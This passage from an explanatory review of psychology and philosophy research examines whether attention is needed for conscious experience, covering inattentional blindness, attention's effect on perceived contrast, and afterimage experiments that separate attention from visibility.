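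People may not have been conscious of that small amount of information. Michael Cohen, who ran the virtual-reality experiment on peripheral colour and was another of the reviewers, compares the result to masked priming, where people say they are guessing but still do better than chance. About half of the people who said "no" in Experiment 3 gave the lowest possible confidence rating for their choice of side. Nartker and colleagues hold that a voluntary judgement about a visible feature is evidence of conscious perception unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. They call this claim tentative and secondary to their finding about sensitivity. Their presumption is reasonable for someone who answers readily, but weaker for someone who denies seeing anything and chooses only because the experimenter insists.

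The same uncertainty affects recordings of brain activity. In 2012 Michael Pitts and colleagues found that one of the brain's electrical responses to an unexpected pattern of lines occurred both in people who noticed the pattern and in people who missed it. Researchers often take such a response to show unconscious processing, but it could reflect a faint experience if people who say they didn't notice the pattern sometimes have one.

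Cohen also objects that many experiments, including his own, do not stop at one yes/no question. Nartker and colleagues reply that most follow-up questions also ask for a "yes" or "no", and that people may be reluctant to take back their first answer. They also point out that some researchers use follow-up questions to count *more* people as blind, by including anyone who reported an object but could not describe it. This criticism is fair, because a person can see that something crossed the screen without being able to name its colour. But Cohen is right that the better experiments give people several chances to report what they saw, and people would have to be extremely cautious for caution to explain every denial.

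The experiments also had no final trial in which participants' only task was to look for the object. Researchers often use such a trial to exclude people who still miss the object, and Nartker and colleagues left it out because they consider that practice controversial. The reviewer replies that researchers can run the trial without excluding anyone. Leaving it out does not undermine the finding that people who said "no" retained information, but it means we cannot tell how many of them missed the object for ordinary reasons, such as blinking or looking away.

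If some of the people who said "no" had a faint experience of the object, inattentional blindness is weaker evidence that awareness requires attention. It still isn't evidence that awareness can occur without attention, because nobody measured how much attention the object received. Nartker and colleagues suggest that their results, if anything, show that people remain aware of some features when they aren't paying attention, but this assumes that the remaining sensitivity was conscious and that attention was absent.

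Other researchers still treat the blindness as real. In *The gorilla in the machine*, Belledonne and Yildirim (2026) propose a new explanation for it, which they call "Perceptual Reframing". They note that people focused on a goal are often unaware of even salient events, and they attribute this to trade-offs that the visual system makes as it goes along.

### Seen and then forgotten?

In 1999 the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe suggested that people may see the unexpected object but forget it before anyone asks about it, which he called "inattentional amnesia". The gorilla would then be like the letters in Sperling's display. The Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing* makes the same comparison. If Wolfe is right, the experiments show that lasting memory requires attention, but leave open whether experience also requires it.

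Wolfe's suggestion is hard to test. To rule out forgetting, experimenters have to ask about the object while it is present or immediately afterwards, but a person who knows the question is coming will look for the object. In one version of the basketball film, experimenters stopped the film while a woman with an umbrella was still crossing the scene and asked viewers which of two people they had seen. Viewers often could not identify her, and did no worse when the film stopped a little later. This result does not rule out Wolfe's suggestion, because viewers may already have forgotten her when they were asked.

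Ward and Scholl (2014), in *Inattentional blindness reflects limitations on perception, not memory*, found a way to surprise the same people more than once. Participants knew that unexpected events could occur, but they expected the wrong kind. They had to report anything unexpected immediately, even while it was still on the screen, and some still missed the next event. Forgetting is a poor explanation for these misses, because participants could report the object while it was in front of them.

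However, the experiment does not address whether participants were cautious about reporting what they saw. Nartker and colleagues point out that participants who said they had noticed something then had to describe it, so someone with only a vague impression might have denied noticing anything. They accept that people may forget part of what they saw, but their own results limit how much forgetting can explain, because people who denied noticing an object could still report some of its features afterwards.

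In a conference abstract, *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, Rensink (2025) used 300 trials instead of a single critical trial. Participants tracked several items on a screen, and on half of the trials a symbol that could direct attention, such as an arrow, appeared among them for 100, 200 or 600 milliseconds. Rensink reasoned that if people saw the arrow and then forgot it, it should have affected them normally before they forgot it, so reported and unreported arrows should have the same effects.

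Using 30 people in each condition, he concludes that the blindness is mostly a failure of perception rather than memory. He also reports that people took longer to extract the parts of a figure when they were not conscious of it. A difference between reported and unreported arrows counts against the simplest forgetting account, in which people see the arrow clearly and then forget it. But people might have seen the unreported arrows faintly, and a faint arrow could have a weaker effect and be easier to forget. The abstract omits the noticing rates and false alarms, so readers can't check how cautious participants were about saying they had seen something.

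### Inattention or surprise?

On the critical trial, participants are neither attending to the object nor expecting it. Mack and Rock found that inattentional blindness vanished once people suspected they would be asked about the object. The suspicion may have led them to attend more widely, but some critics argue that the method really manipulates expectation. Mack replied that people also miss things they have been told to look for, as in the attentional blink and change blindness. These examples show that some failures to notice don't require surprise, but not how much surprise contributes to inattentional blindness.

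Rensink's design addresses the question more directly. His participants soon learned that a test item would appear on about half of the trials, so if lack of expectation were the cause, they should almost always have seen it. If tracking the other items used up their attention, they should have kept missing it. He concludes that lack of attention is responsible. However, inattentional blindness is usually defined as missing something unexpected, so his experiment is more like a dual task and has the same weakness, which is that participants may still have had some attention to spare.

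Zivony and Eimer report in *Expectation-based blindness* that people can fail to notice an object, even when attending fully to it, because they expected a different kind of object. If so, some people might have missed the gorilla partly because they expected only basketball players. The standard experiment removes attention and expectation together, so its noticing rates cannot show how much of the blindness comes from the lack of each.

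## Measure whether attention changes how things look

Attention might change how things look, as well as whether people notice them. For example, it might make one patch of stripes look bolder than an identical patch beside it. Hermann von Helmholtz and William James thought that attention intensifies a sensation, while Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation, thought that it does not. The disagreement is hard to settle by asking people how an unattended thing looks, because they will attend to it when asked.

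### A dot and two striped patches

In *Attention alters appearance*, Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) avoided this problem by asking people about the tilt of striped patches instead. Participants kept their eyes on the centre of a screen. A small black dot flashed for 67 milliseconds, either at the centre (the neutral cue) or just above where one of two patches was about to appear. After another 53 milliseconds, the patches appeared for 40 milliseconds, one on each side of the centre, each with stripes tilted to the left or right. Participants reported the tilt of whichever patch looked higher in contrast, which is the difference in brightness between the lightest and darkest points divided by the sum of those two brightnesses. A single key press showed both which patch they had chosen and which way they thought it tilted.

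A dot that appears suddenly captures bottom-up attention, and the effect peaks after about 120 milliseconds. The patches disappeared 160 milliseconds after the dot appeared, too soon for participants to move their eyes. The dot was unrelated to the contrast or tilt of either patch, and the experimenters told participants so.

One patch, the standard, had the same contrast on every trial, while the contrast of the other, the test, varied. People choose the test more often as its contrast rises, and the contrast at which they choose it on 50% of trials is the *point of subjective equality*. The table shows how to find this point when the standard has a contrast of 22%. The table's percentages are invented, but they reach 50% at the contrasts that Carrasco and colleagues reported.

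| Contrast of the test patch | Test chosen, neutral cue | Test chosen, dot above the test | Test chosen, dot above the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6% | 24% | 2% |
| 16% | 21% | **50%** | 8% |
| 22% | **50%** | 79% | 27% |
| 28% | 73% | 92% | **50%** |

With the neutral cue, the two patches matched when both were 22%. A cued 16% patch matched an uncued 22% patch, and a cued 22% patch matched an uncued 28% one. In an experiment with fainter patches, a cued 3.5% patch matched an uncued 6% patch, and a cued 6% patch matched an uncued 8.5% one. Sixteen people took part in each experiment, including three trained members of the laboratory.

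### Contrast gain

Carrasco and colleagues explain these shifts by *contrast gain*, an effect of attention that earlier studies had found in recordings from visual neurons. A neuron responds more strongly as contrast rises, until its response levels off. A common formula for this is:

R(c) = cⁿ/(cⁿ + σⁿ)

c is contrast (not the criterion, as in signal detection theory), σ is the contrast that produces half the maximum response, and n determines how steeply the response rises. Under contrast gain, attention multiplies c. With a gain of 1.2, a cued 20% patch produces the same response as an uncued 24% patch, whatever the values of n and σ. For example, if n is 2 and σ is 20%, an uncued 20% patch produces 50% of the maximum response, while a cued 20% patch and an uncued 24% patch both produce 59%.

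If attention instead multiplied the response itself (response gain), its effect would be greatest at high contrasts, where contrast gain has little effect because the response has already levelled off.

A single gain does not fit the measurements exactly, because the ratio between the matching contrasts falls from about 1.7 for the faintest cued patch to about 1.3 for the strongest. Block (2010), in *Attention and Mental Paint*, says that drawing attention to one patch no doubt lowers the apparent contrast of the other, so these ratios may also overstate the boost to the cued patch.

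The neural evidence has also become less clear. *A three-response task reveals how attention alters decision criteria but not appearance* (Schneider and Malik, 2021) cites later recordings in which attention generally did not work through contrast gain. Schneider and Malik take this as support for their view that attention leaves appearance unchanged, but attention could change appearance through another mechanism.

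### Does the dot change the look or the decision?

People might choose the cued patch more often because they favour the side with the dot. Carrasco and colleagues tested this with two control experiments. In one, the patches appeared 500 milliseconds after the dot, when its automatic effect on attention should have worn off, and the dot made no systematic difference. In the other, ten people reported which patch looked *lower* in contrast. They chose the cued patch less often, whereas favouring the cued side would have led them to choose it more often.

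Prinzmetal, Long and Leonhardt repeated the original experiment in 2008 and got the same result, but attributed it to guessing. They argued that when patches are barely visible, a dot leads people to believe something was beside it. In a detection task, the dot affected people's bias but did not increase their sensitivity (d′). The results were the same when the dot came after the patches, and people chose the cued side even on trials with no patch. The effect disappeared with higher-contrast patches.

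Guessing cannot fully explain the effect, though it is a good explanation for very faint patches. Schneider and Komlos (2008), in *Attention biases decisions but does not alter appearance*, reproduced the effect with cued patches of 15% to 35% contrast, which are easy to see. They accepted that the dot influences people's choices, but argued that the choices do not reveal how the patches look.

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a cued 20% patch or an uncued 24% patch. Attention may have made the cued patch look 1.2 times as strong, so that the two look equal. Alternatively, the patches may look just as they are, and she may choose the cued one unless the other looks more than 1.2 times as strong. In the model that Schneider and Komlos use, she chooses the cued patch when:

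d + a > k

d is the difference in contrast between the cued and uncued patches, measured on a logarithmic scale and blurred by noise, a is the amount that attention adds to the cued patch's apparent contrast, and k is the observer's criterion. She is equally likely to choose either patch when the average value of d is k − a, so the experiment measures only the difference between k and a. Asking which patch has the lower contrast does not separate the two, because an observer who is biased to treat the cued patch as the higher one can reverse her answer.

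Schneider and Komlos therefore asked people whether the two patches had the same contrast. In their model, people answer "same" when d + a is between −k and k. A larger k makes them say "same" more often, but they still say it most often when d = −a. If attention makes a 20% patch look like a 24% one, people should say "same" most often when the cued patch is 20% and the uncued patch is 24%.

Fourteen people made both kinds of judgement. When they chose the patch with the higher contrast, the dot shifted their answers at all five contrasts tested. When they judged whether the patches had the same contrast, the dot produced no significant shift at any of the five. In a second experiment, twelve people found out which question to answer only after the patches had disappeared, so they could not have attended differently for the two questions. The equality judgements again showed no significant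 shift. The effect on choosing the higher contrast was weaker than in the first experiment and significant only at the two lowest contrasts.

In the first experiment, the two kinds of judgement also differed significantly from each other at nearly every contrast, so the evidence for decision bias includes more than a failure to find an effect.

### The argument over equality judgements

In 2010 Anton-Erxleben, Abrams and Carrasco reported that attention raised apparent contrast with both kinds of judgement. Schneider and Malik describe the exchange that followed. Schneider argued in 2011 that the small patches in this experiment had skewed the curves at low contrast, and that the effect disappeared when he took this into account. Anton-Erxleben and colleagues replied that the contrast at which people most often said "same" had still shifted. Beck and Schneider objected in 2017 that the skew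 affects this measure too.

Anton-Erxleben and colleagues also argued that equality judgements cannot distinguish a change in appearance from a change in criterion. This is a serious problem for Schneider and Komlos, who assume that people tolerate equal differences in both directions. Someone might instead accept two patches as the same when the cued one looks slightly weaker, but not when it looks slightly stronger. This would shift the curve sideways, which could mimic or hide a change in appearance. Schneider and Komlos say that such uneven tolerance would skew the curve, but according to their own equations, it would only shift the curve.

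Schneider and Malik later used uneven tolerance in their own explanation. They let people answer that the cued patch had the higher contrast, that the uncued one did, or that the two were equal. Their "uncertainty stealing" hypothesis is that when people cannot tell which patch has the higher contrast, the cue makes them less likely to answer "equal" and more likely to choose the cued patch.

The analysis included 20 people, after the researchers excluded 10 others for imprecise answers. On average, the cued patch seemed slightly higher in contrast than it was, but not significantly so (p = 0.054 at the highest contrast). People with a narrower criterion for "equal" tended to show a larger shift (correlation −0.54). If attention changed appearance, the size of the shift should not depend on that criterion, so the correlation supports decision bias. But a cue appeared on every trial, so Schneider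 and Malik could not check whether it had narrowed anyone's criterion. Their conclusion that attention has no remaining effect on appearance is also too strong, because the average shift was close to significant.

Beck and Schneider suggest that the cue makes a patch more salient, so that it stands out without looking higher in contrast. But salience may itself affect appearance. *Saliency Changes Appearance* (Kerzel, Schönhammer and colleagues, 2011) reports that patches that stood out because of their orientation or motion seemed higher in contrast, even though the experiment found no electrical sign that they had captured attention. This experiment also relied on comparing two patches, so decision bias could explain its result.

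### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The dispute is unresolved. Both sides accept that attention affects which patch people choose, and decision bias probably explains part of the effect. Carrasco and her collaborators maintain that their control experiments rule it out as the whole explanation. Schneider and Malik accept that the effect disappears when the dot comes after the patches, although Prinzmetal and colleagues found otherwise with faint patches. The disappearance shows that the presence of a dot is not enough to produce the effect, but it leaves open whether attention changes how the patches look or how people decide between them.

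In *Transient Attention Does Change the Appearance*, Zhang, Cai and Zhou (2019) told people only after the patches had gone whether to report the higher or the lower contrast. Attention made a 22% patch look like about 27%, but a 60% patch look like about 52%. A simple bias towards calling the cued patch higher would have raised both figures, and so would simple contrast gain, so the result counts against both that bias and Carrasco's explanation. However, it comes from a conference abstract, and a more complicated bias that depends on contrast might still explain it.

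Block considers it settled that the effect is perceptual, partly because of an experiment by Ling and Carrasco that measured the tilt aftereffect of a grating instead of asking people to choose. Attending to a grating at 70% contrast increased the aftereffect as much as raising its contrast to 81–84% would have. This is good evidence that attention changes visual processing, but it does not show that the grating looked different. Kanai and colleagues found that attention can change the aftereffect of a grating that people have not seen, and Block acknowledges that the perceptual effect might be partly unconscious.

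He also cites an experiment that replaced the dot with a sound on one side. The sound raised apparent contrast by about 5 percentage points, and people with larger increases in early visual activity showed larger shifts in judgement. This helps to answer Schneider's earlier objection that the dot interacts with the patch in the visual system without involving attention, although a sound could still bias a decision. Ling and Carrasco (2007) also dispute the objection in *Transient covert attention does alter appearance*.

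More recent work tries to measure appearance and bias separately. Itthipuripat and colleagues reported in 2019 that attention affected equality judgements at low contrasts, though Schneider disputes their analysis. *Dissociable Neural Mechanisms Underlie the Effects of Attention on Visual Appearance* (2023) attributes changes in appearance and response bias to different neural mechanisms. If this is right, both sides have identified a real effect, but researchers still need people's reports to link the neural measure of appearance to experience.

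Ishaq and Goddard (2026), in *Attention biases the appearance of rapidly alternating stimuli*, alternated two colours in the same place instead of cueing one side. People judged that the more salient colour was present for more of the time. Deliberately attending to one of two equally salient colours had a smaller effect. A preference for one side cannot explain these results, but people might still be biased towards reporting the attended colour as dominant.

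Computer models also cannot settle whether attention changes people's experience or only their choices. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a neural network that reproduces the shift in choices. With a standard contrast of 0.10, the network's point of subjective equality was 0.09 when the test was cued and 0.11 when the standard was cued. This shows that a mechanism of attention can produce the shift, which neither side denies.

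### Which appearance is accurate?

Block takes the change in appearance to be real and uses it against *representationism*, the view that what an experience is like is determined by how it represents the world. A patch with 22% contrast looks different when a person attends to it, even though the patch has not changed. If the two experiences represent different contrasts, at least one seems to be inaccurate. If they represent the same contrast, both can be accurate, but something other than what they represent must explain why they feel different. Block calls this extra quality "mental paint".

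Block argues that there is no good reason to call either experience an illusion. If accuracy required a certain amount of attention, someone distracted by a telephone call might see nothing accurately. If it depended on how much attention the patch received relative to other things, there would have to be a cutoff, but attention varies gradually and unevenly across the visual field. Calling the attended appearance the illusion does not help, because a person can attend to many points that are equally far from the two patches, and the 22% patch may look slightly different each time, with no appearance having a better claim to accuracy than the others. *Can Representationism Explain how Attention Affects Appearances?* (2018) calls this kind of difficulty a "Problem of Arbitrary Phenomenal Variation" and considers Block's version an improvement on earlier ones.

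A representationist can reply that experience represents a range of contrasts. Without attention, the patch might look somewhere between 16% and 28%, and with attention somewhere between 22% and 34%. Both ranges include 22%, so both experiences would be accurate. Block accepts that perception may represent ranges, but denies that this captures what the experience is like. People can easily see a difference of 6 percentage points, so in his view no single look corresponds to the whole range.

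James Stazicker and others argue that attention makes experience more *determinate*. An unattended patch might look somewhere between 16% and 28%, and an attended one somewhere between 20% and 24%. This would explain why Prinzmetal and colleagues found in 1997 that attention made people's judgements less variable but did not change the average. It does not explain the shift Carrasco found, because narrowing a range around the same centre should make the response curve steeper without moving the point where it crosses 50%. The range would also have to move upwards. In a later paper, Block argues that representationism implies that people perceive things less precisely when those things are unattended and away from the centre of gaze, but that the evidence is against this.

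In *Beyond Veridicality*, Jung (2026) responds by loosening the connection between what an experience represents and whether it is accurate. Following Wu's account of attention as selection for action, she proposes that the content of an experience also depends on how it guides action. The attended and unattended patches could then differ in content without either being an illusion. But she needs an independent way to identify this extra content. Otherwise, a representationist could explain any difference in experience by assuming a difference in how it guides action.

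*Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* replies that the same dilemma arises for anyone who accepts that attention changes appearance, so it is not a special reason to reject representationism. Beck and Schneider reject Block's premise that attention changes appearance. They think it changes only salience, but that salience creates similar difficulties for representationism.

### What a change in appearance would imply

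If attention makes a patch look higher in contrast, it changes an experience the person already has. This does not show that she needs attention to experience the patch. The uncued patch is not a test of experience without attention, because people had to compare it with the cued one and so probably paid some attention to it. According to Block, people who are not attending to the 3.5% patch cannot see it, so attention may sometimes determine whether people see a faint patch. But a small increase in physical contrast would also make the patch visible, so the example does not show that every experience requires attention.

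A change in appearance would not show whether attention and consciousness are the same thing. Attention could affect experience without being experience, as a volume control affects a radio's sound without being the sound. But someone who identifies attention with consciousness can also expect a change in attention to change experience. Testing whether attention is a component of an experience requires evidence about what remains when attention is removed, which Carrasco's experiments were not designed to provide.

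## Vary attention and visibility independently

Carrasco's experiments changed where people attended and measured how a patch looked. The experiments on hidden digits changed attention while the digit stayed hidden. Neither design shows what awareness adds when attention stays the same. Comparing seen with unseen stimuli does not either, because attention usually changes along with visibility.

### Four conditions in an invented example

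Suppose people look at a patch of stripes, called the inducer, and then time the afterimage it leaves. The experimenter makes the inducer visible or hides it, and separately lets people attend to it or keeps them busy with something else. The durations below are invented.

| | Attended | Unattended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | 4 s | 5 s | 4.5 s |
| **Invisible** | 2 s | 3 s | 2.5 s |
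| **Average** | 3 s | 4 s | |

A *main effect* is the difference one factor makes, averaged over the other. For attention it is 3 − 4 = −1 second, and for visibility it is 4.5 − 2.5 = +2 seconds. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the other. Attention shortens the duration by one second whether or not people see the inducer, so the interaction here is (4 − 5) − (2 − 3) = 0.

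An experimenter who compared only the "visible and attended" and "invisible and unattended" conditions would find that afterimages lasted 4 seconds in the first and 3 seconds in the second. She might conclude that attention and awareness together lengthen afterimages, and would have no evidence that attention shortens them.

A missing interaction is weaker evidence than it looks. If the four averages are independent and equally precise, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting a one-second interaction as reliably as a one-second main effect would take about four times as many people. The result also depends on whether the effects are measured in seconds or as proportions. Attention shortens the visible inducer's afterimage by a fifth but the invisible one's by a third, so an analysis of proportions would show an interaction in the same data. The directions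 of the two effects are more secure because they stay the same on any scale that keeps the durations in the same order.

### Opposite effects on real afterimages

Koch and Tsuchiya's argument from afterimages relied on separate experiments, one on attention and another on awareness. An early attempt to combine them is in a section of Tsuchiya's 2005 thesis, *Withdrawing attention enhances the intensity of afterimages*. Five people, including Tsuchiya, looked at striped patches that were either plainly visible or hidden by continuous flash suppression. In half the conditions, they also counted the 4s in a rapid stream of digits at the centre of gaze. They then compared the afterimage with a real striped patch, and the experimenter adjusted the patch's contrast until the two matched.

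Hiding the inducer made the afterimage fainter (F = 18.30, p = 0.0006), and counting digits made it stronger (F = 4.86, p = 0.04). There was no sign of an interaction (F = 0.15, p = 0.70). But the effect of attention was small and not significant when Tsuchiya tested it separately with the inducer visible (p = 0.11) or hidden (p = 0.09). The experiment had five participants, so it could easily have missed an interaction.

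The best-known version is van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch's *Opposing effects of attention and consciousness on afterimages* (2010), which measured how long the afterimage lasted. People did an easy or a hard task at the centre of gaze, which left more or less attention for the inducer without changing the display. Flash suppression again hid the inducer in half the conditions. Attending to the inducer shortened the afterimage and seeing the inducer lengthened it, with no interaction between the two effects, as in the invented table.

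Flash suppression adds a flickering pattern to the display, so the visible and invisible conditions differed in more than awareness. Van Boxtel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with inducers that went in and out of view on their own. They used binocular rivalry, in which the two eyes receive different images and people see first one and then the other, and Troxler fading, in which a steady patch away from the centre of gaze gradually disappears. Both methods gave similar results.

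Troxler fading also complicates the visible conditions. According to *Consciousness and attention*, a patch fades faster when people attend to it. Attending to a visible inducer might therefore shorten its afterimage by making the inducer disappear sooner, which would be an effect of visibility. Van Boxtel and colleagues corrected for such simultaneous changes, and this explanation would not apply to inducers that were hidden throughout.

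A later replication is a bigger problem. *Re-examining the influence of attention and consciousness on visual afterimage duration* (2017) used the same procedure with more trials and more people. As before, seeing the inducer lengthened the afterimage, but so did attending to it. The opposite effects are among the most quoted evidence that attention and awareness are different processes, but the effect of attention, which was also the weaker of the two in Tsuchiya's thesis, failed to replicate.

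### Which visual channels produce the effect

In *A Dissociation of Attention and Awareness*, Brascamp, van Boxtel and colleagues (2010) looked for the source of the opposite effects in two kinds of visual channel. Phase-sensitive channels respond to stripes only if the light and dark bars fall in particular places, while phase-insensitive channels respond to stripes of a given width and tilt wherever the bars fall.

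Both kinds of channel adapt when someone stares at an inducer, but they have opposite effects on the afterimage. An afterimage is light where the inducer was dark, so it must come from phase-sensitive channels, which register where the bars were. The more these channels adapt, the stronger the afterimage. Adaptation in phase-insensitive channels makes all similar stripes harder to detect, including those of the afterimage, so the afterimage looks weaker. How long it lasts depends on the balance between the two kinds of adaptation.

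Brascamp and colleagues found that attention and awareness each increased adaptation in both kinds of channel. Attention and awareness could still have opposite effects on the afterimage, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | Added to phase-sensitive adaptation | Added to phase-insensitive adaptation | Net change in the afterimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to the inducer | +1 | +2 | −1 |
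| Seeing the inducer | +3 | +1 | +2 |

So attention and awareness need not have opposite effects on any neuron, since each could strengthen the same two processes in different proportions. Their effects still differed, because they were correlated with each other in the phase-insensitive channels but not in the phase-sensitive ones.

*Consciousness and attention* reports that hiding the inducer shortens the afterimage when the stripes are wide but lengthens it when they are narrow. The older experiments in which withdrawing attention lengthened afterimages also used narrow stripes, so for those stimuli, seeing the inducer and attending to it both seem to shorten the afterimage. If stripe width can reverse the effect of visibility, some less obvious difference might have reversed the effect of attention in the 2017 replication, though this is a guess.

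### What opposite effects can prove

The argument for two processes assumes that more of a single process would either always lengthen afterimages or always shorten them. If attention and awareness were one process, attending to the inducer and seeing it would both increase that process, so they could not have opposite effects on how long afterimages last.

The word "always" is the weak point, because more of a single process might lengthen the afterimage up to a point and shorten it after that. Experiments that vary one factor at a time cannot exclude this possibility, but the four-condition design can provide stronger evidence against it. In the invented table, the single process would be weakest in the invisible, unattended condition (3 seconds) and strongest in the visible, attended one (4 seconds), with the other two conditions (2 and 5 seconds) in between. Whichever of those two comes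 first, the duration would have to change direction twice as the process gets stronger, and nobody has proposed a reason why it should.

If the pattern is real, it is good evidence that the two manipulations do different things, but it does not establish that they manipulate attention and awareness. Flash suppression weakens the signal from one eye early in the visual system. The weaker signal could both shorten the afterimage and keep the inducer out of awareness, without awareness affecting the afterimage. The tests with rivalry and fading do not rule this out, because the early signal may fluctuate even when the display does not. When moving dots make a steady inducer vanish from view (motion-induced blindness), its afterimage is as strong and lasts as long as usual, which suggests that the effect on the afterimage depends on where in the visual system the suppression happens.

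Van Boxtel later measured afterimages across the full range of inducer contrasts, in *Different signal enhancement pathways of attention and consciousness underlie perception in humans*. The best-fitting model had two successive stages, each with a response that levels off as its input grows. Visibility affected only the first stage and attention only the second. This fits the idea that suppression acts early. It is hard to reconcile with the view that awareness is the last step in perception, unless the first stage reflects the strength of the signal rather than the experience itself.

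Effects in the same direction would not show that there is only one process. Tallon-Baudry (2012), in *On the Neural Mechanisms Subserving Consciousness and Attention*, uses the analogy of a puzzling modern painting. A bright lamp and an art critic's explanation both help a visitor see it better, but light and speech are very different. The 2017 result therefore removes one piece of evidence for two processes but provides little evidence that there is only one.

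*Consciousness and attention* describes a priming experiment by Van den Bussche and colleagues in which people responded to a target after a prime that called for either the same response or the opposite one. A prime that people neither saw nor attended to had no effect. Attending to an unseen prime sped up responses when it matched the target. Making an unattended prime visible slowed responses when it conflicted with the target. When people both saw and attended to the prime, both effects occurred.

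Here attention and visibility each increase priming, but in different ways, which a single process would have trouble explaining. *Consciousness and attention* attributes the difference to distinct neuronal mechanisms, but response times alone cannot establish that. A visible conflicting prime might slow people down because they notice the conflict and hesitate. That delay would result from seeing the prime, so it would be weak evidence about how they came to see it.

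### Activity in primary visual cortex

When *Consciousness and attention* appeared in 2010, nobody had used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, to compare all four conditions. Watanabe and colleagues did so a year later and found that attention changed the signal in primary visual cortex but visibility did not. This is the rare experiment that Koch and Tsuchiya discussed in 2012. It fits the earlier finding by Bahrami and colleagues that the load of a central task changes the response to hidden images in the same area. *Category-selective activity during subjective (un)awareness* takes the result to indicate that, at a basic level, the brain processes invisible stimuli much as it does visible ones.

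If Watanabe and colleagues are right, attention may explain some earlier findings of stronger signals for seen stimuli. For example, Hsieh and Tse reported in 2010 that the signal in early visual areas fell when a stimulus disappeared from people's experience and rose when it came back. Changes in attention at those moments could produce the same pattern.

Their conclusion about visibility rests on failing to find a difference, but in 2013 Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger found that activity in primary visual cortex was lower when flash suppression hid the stimulus. A positive result generally counts for more than a null one. Lower activity there is also plausible because researchers usually think suppression begins in or near that region.

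The disagreement matters less for the relation between attention and awareness than it may seem, because both experiments could be detecting the effect of the method used to hide the stimulus. Even if suppression reduces the signal in primary visual cortex, activity there might contribute nothing directly to experience. Functional MRI is also an indirect measure. Nani, Manuello and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention* that its signal roughly reflects the brain's electrical activity and that the link between the two is still debated.

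### Separate rhythms for attention and awareness

Wyart and Tallon-Baudry (2008) kept the display the same and let visibility vary from trial to trial, using a stimulus so faint that people saw it about half the time. They directed spatial attention with a cue and recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, a method with much better time resolution than functional MRI.

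Seeing the stimulus and attending to its location were linked to different fast rhythms in brain activity. When people saw the stimulus, activity at 54 to 64 cycles per second was stronger over the back of the head, on the side opposite the stimulus, from 250 to 500 milliseconds after it appeared. Attention was linked to activity at 76 to 90 cycles per second over parietal regions, from 350 to 500 milliseconds. The effects did not interact, so the rhythm linked to seeing was about as strong whether or not people were attending to the right place.

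This is the clearest neural separation in the four-condition studies, and it avoids the problem of a changed display. However, Wyart and Tallon-Baudry could not precisely locate the sources of the rhythms from their recordings. People also had to report the faint stimulus wherever it appeared, so they probably kept some attention on the uncued side, and the "unattended" trials were only less attended.

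Sorting trials by report creates a further problem. Suppose attention raises the proportion of stimuli that people see from 40% to 60%. The unseen trials would then be the weakest 40% of the attended trials but the weakest 60% of the unattended ones, so the two groups would differ in the strength of the evidence as well as in attention. The problem is smaller when attention has less effect on what people report.

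Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, compared people who missed stimuli because of a perceptual impairment with people who missed them because of an attentional one. They made performance equal in the two cases so that brain activity would not differ only because one impairment was more severe. Electrical recordings still showed different neural mechanisms. The result shows that people can miss a stimulus in more than one way, which Dehaene's distinction between weak stimuli and strong but unattended ones already predicts.

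### How the reviews interpret the evidence

Tallon-Baudry concludes that attention and consciousness rely on distinct neural properties. She proposes that they separately influence a person's decision about what to report, and that their contributions add up. If attention were a gateway to consciousness, every neural sign of consciousness should change when attention changes, but the slower of the two rhythms did not change with attention.

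Tallon-Baudry also questions two apparent similarities. Attention and higher contrast both strengthen the response of visual neurons, which is why Carrasco and colleagues could explain one in terms of the other. But in monkeys' primary visual cortex, the response to a high-contrast pattern also peaks 30 to 40 milliseconds earlier, and attention has little or no such effect on early responses. An experiment in V4 that compared attention and contrast directly found that both changed how strongly neurons fired, but only contrast changed how soon. This shows that two things can improve detection through different mechanisms, though she acknowledges that it doesn't decide how attention and consciousness are related.

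Attention and awareness are also similar in that both are accompanied by activity in the frontal and parietal network. Tallon-Baudry notes that parts of this network also respond to things people are unaware of. The intraparietal sulcus, where Cowan and colleagues place the focus of attention, reacts to hidden numbers, and the anterior cingulate cortex reacts to mistakes people do not realise they have made. Activity there is therefore not enough for awareness. Some of it may also result from awareness, because people can think about what they have seen.

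Maier and Tsuchiya reach a similar view about separate mechanisms, as do Nani and colleagues, who accept that the patterns of activity overlap but call the two processes essentially separate. Nani and colleagues associate the contents of phenomenal consciousness with synchronised networks in the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. In their model, attention acts only afterwards, through frontal and parietal networks, and gives people focal awareness of particular features. This claim about order goes well beyond what the four-condition experiments have shown. In Wyart and Tallon-Baudry's data, the rhythm linked to seeing did appear about 100 milliseconds before the one linked to attention, but the cue had directed attention before the stimulus arrived, so attention may have acted earlier without a detectable effect on that rhythm.

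In their 2020 review, *Recent evidence that attention is necessary, but not sufficient, for conscious perception*, Noah and Mangun dispute the double dissociation. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because consciousness could depend on attention even if the two have separate rhythms. Neural and behavioural signs of awareness that persist without attention would count against their view, but the unattended condition in these experiments only reduced attention.

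### What to check in each condition

The invisible, attended condition is the hardest to trust because people cannot deliberately attend to something they do not know is there. In the afterimage experiments, an easy central task leaves attention free, but that attention might go to the flashing pattern that hides the inducer instead of the inducer itself. A reader should therefore look for a sign that attention reached the right place when the stimulus was invisible, such as faster responses to a probe there, and not just for evidence that the attention manipulation worked with visible stimuli. An experimenter who finds no effect of attention on invisible stimuli needs this check before concluding that attention cannot affect them.

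Hiding the stimulus may also change how much attention people have left, because flashes and visible inducers are both distracting. Performance on the central task should be about the same in the visible and invisible conditions; otherwise, visibility has altered attention and the two factors are no longer independent. Tsuchiya's procedure can conceal such a difference because it adjusted the speed of the digits to hold accuracy near 79%, so the speed people reached matters as well as their accuracy.

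Visibility can also change the task. Someone who saw a tilted patch on the left knows what kind of afterimage to expect and where, while someone who saw only flashes has to search for it. The person searching may notice the afterimage later, or give up on it sooner, even if it lasts just as long. Experimenters can reduce this problem by telling people beforehand where the afterimage will be and by including catch trials with no inducer.

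## Decide whether attention is a prerequisite, a consequence or a component

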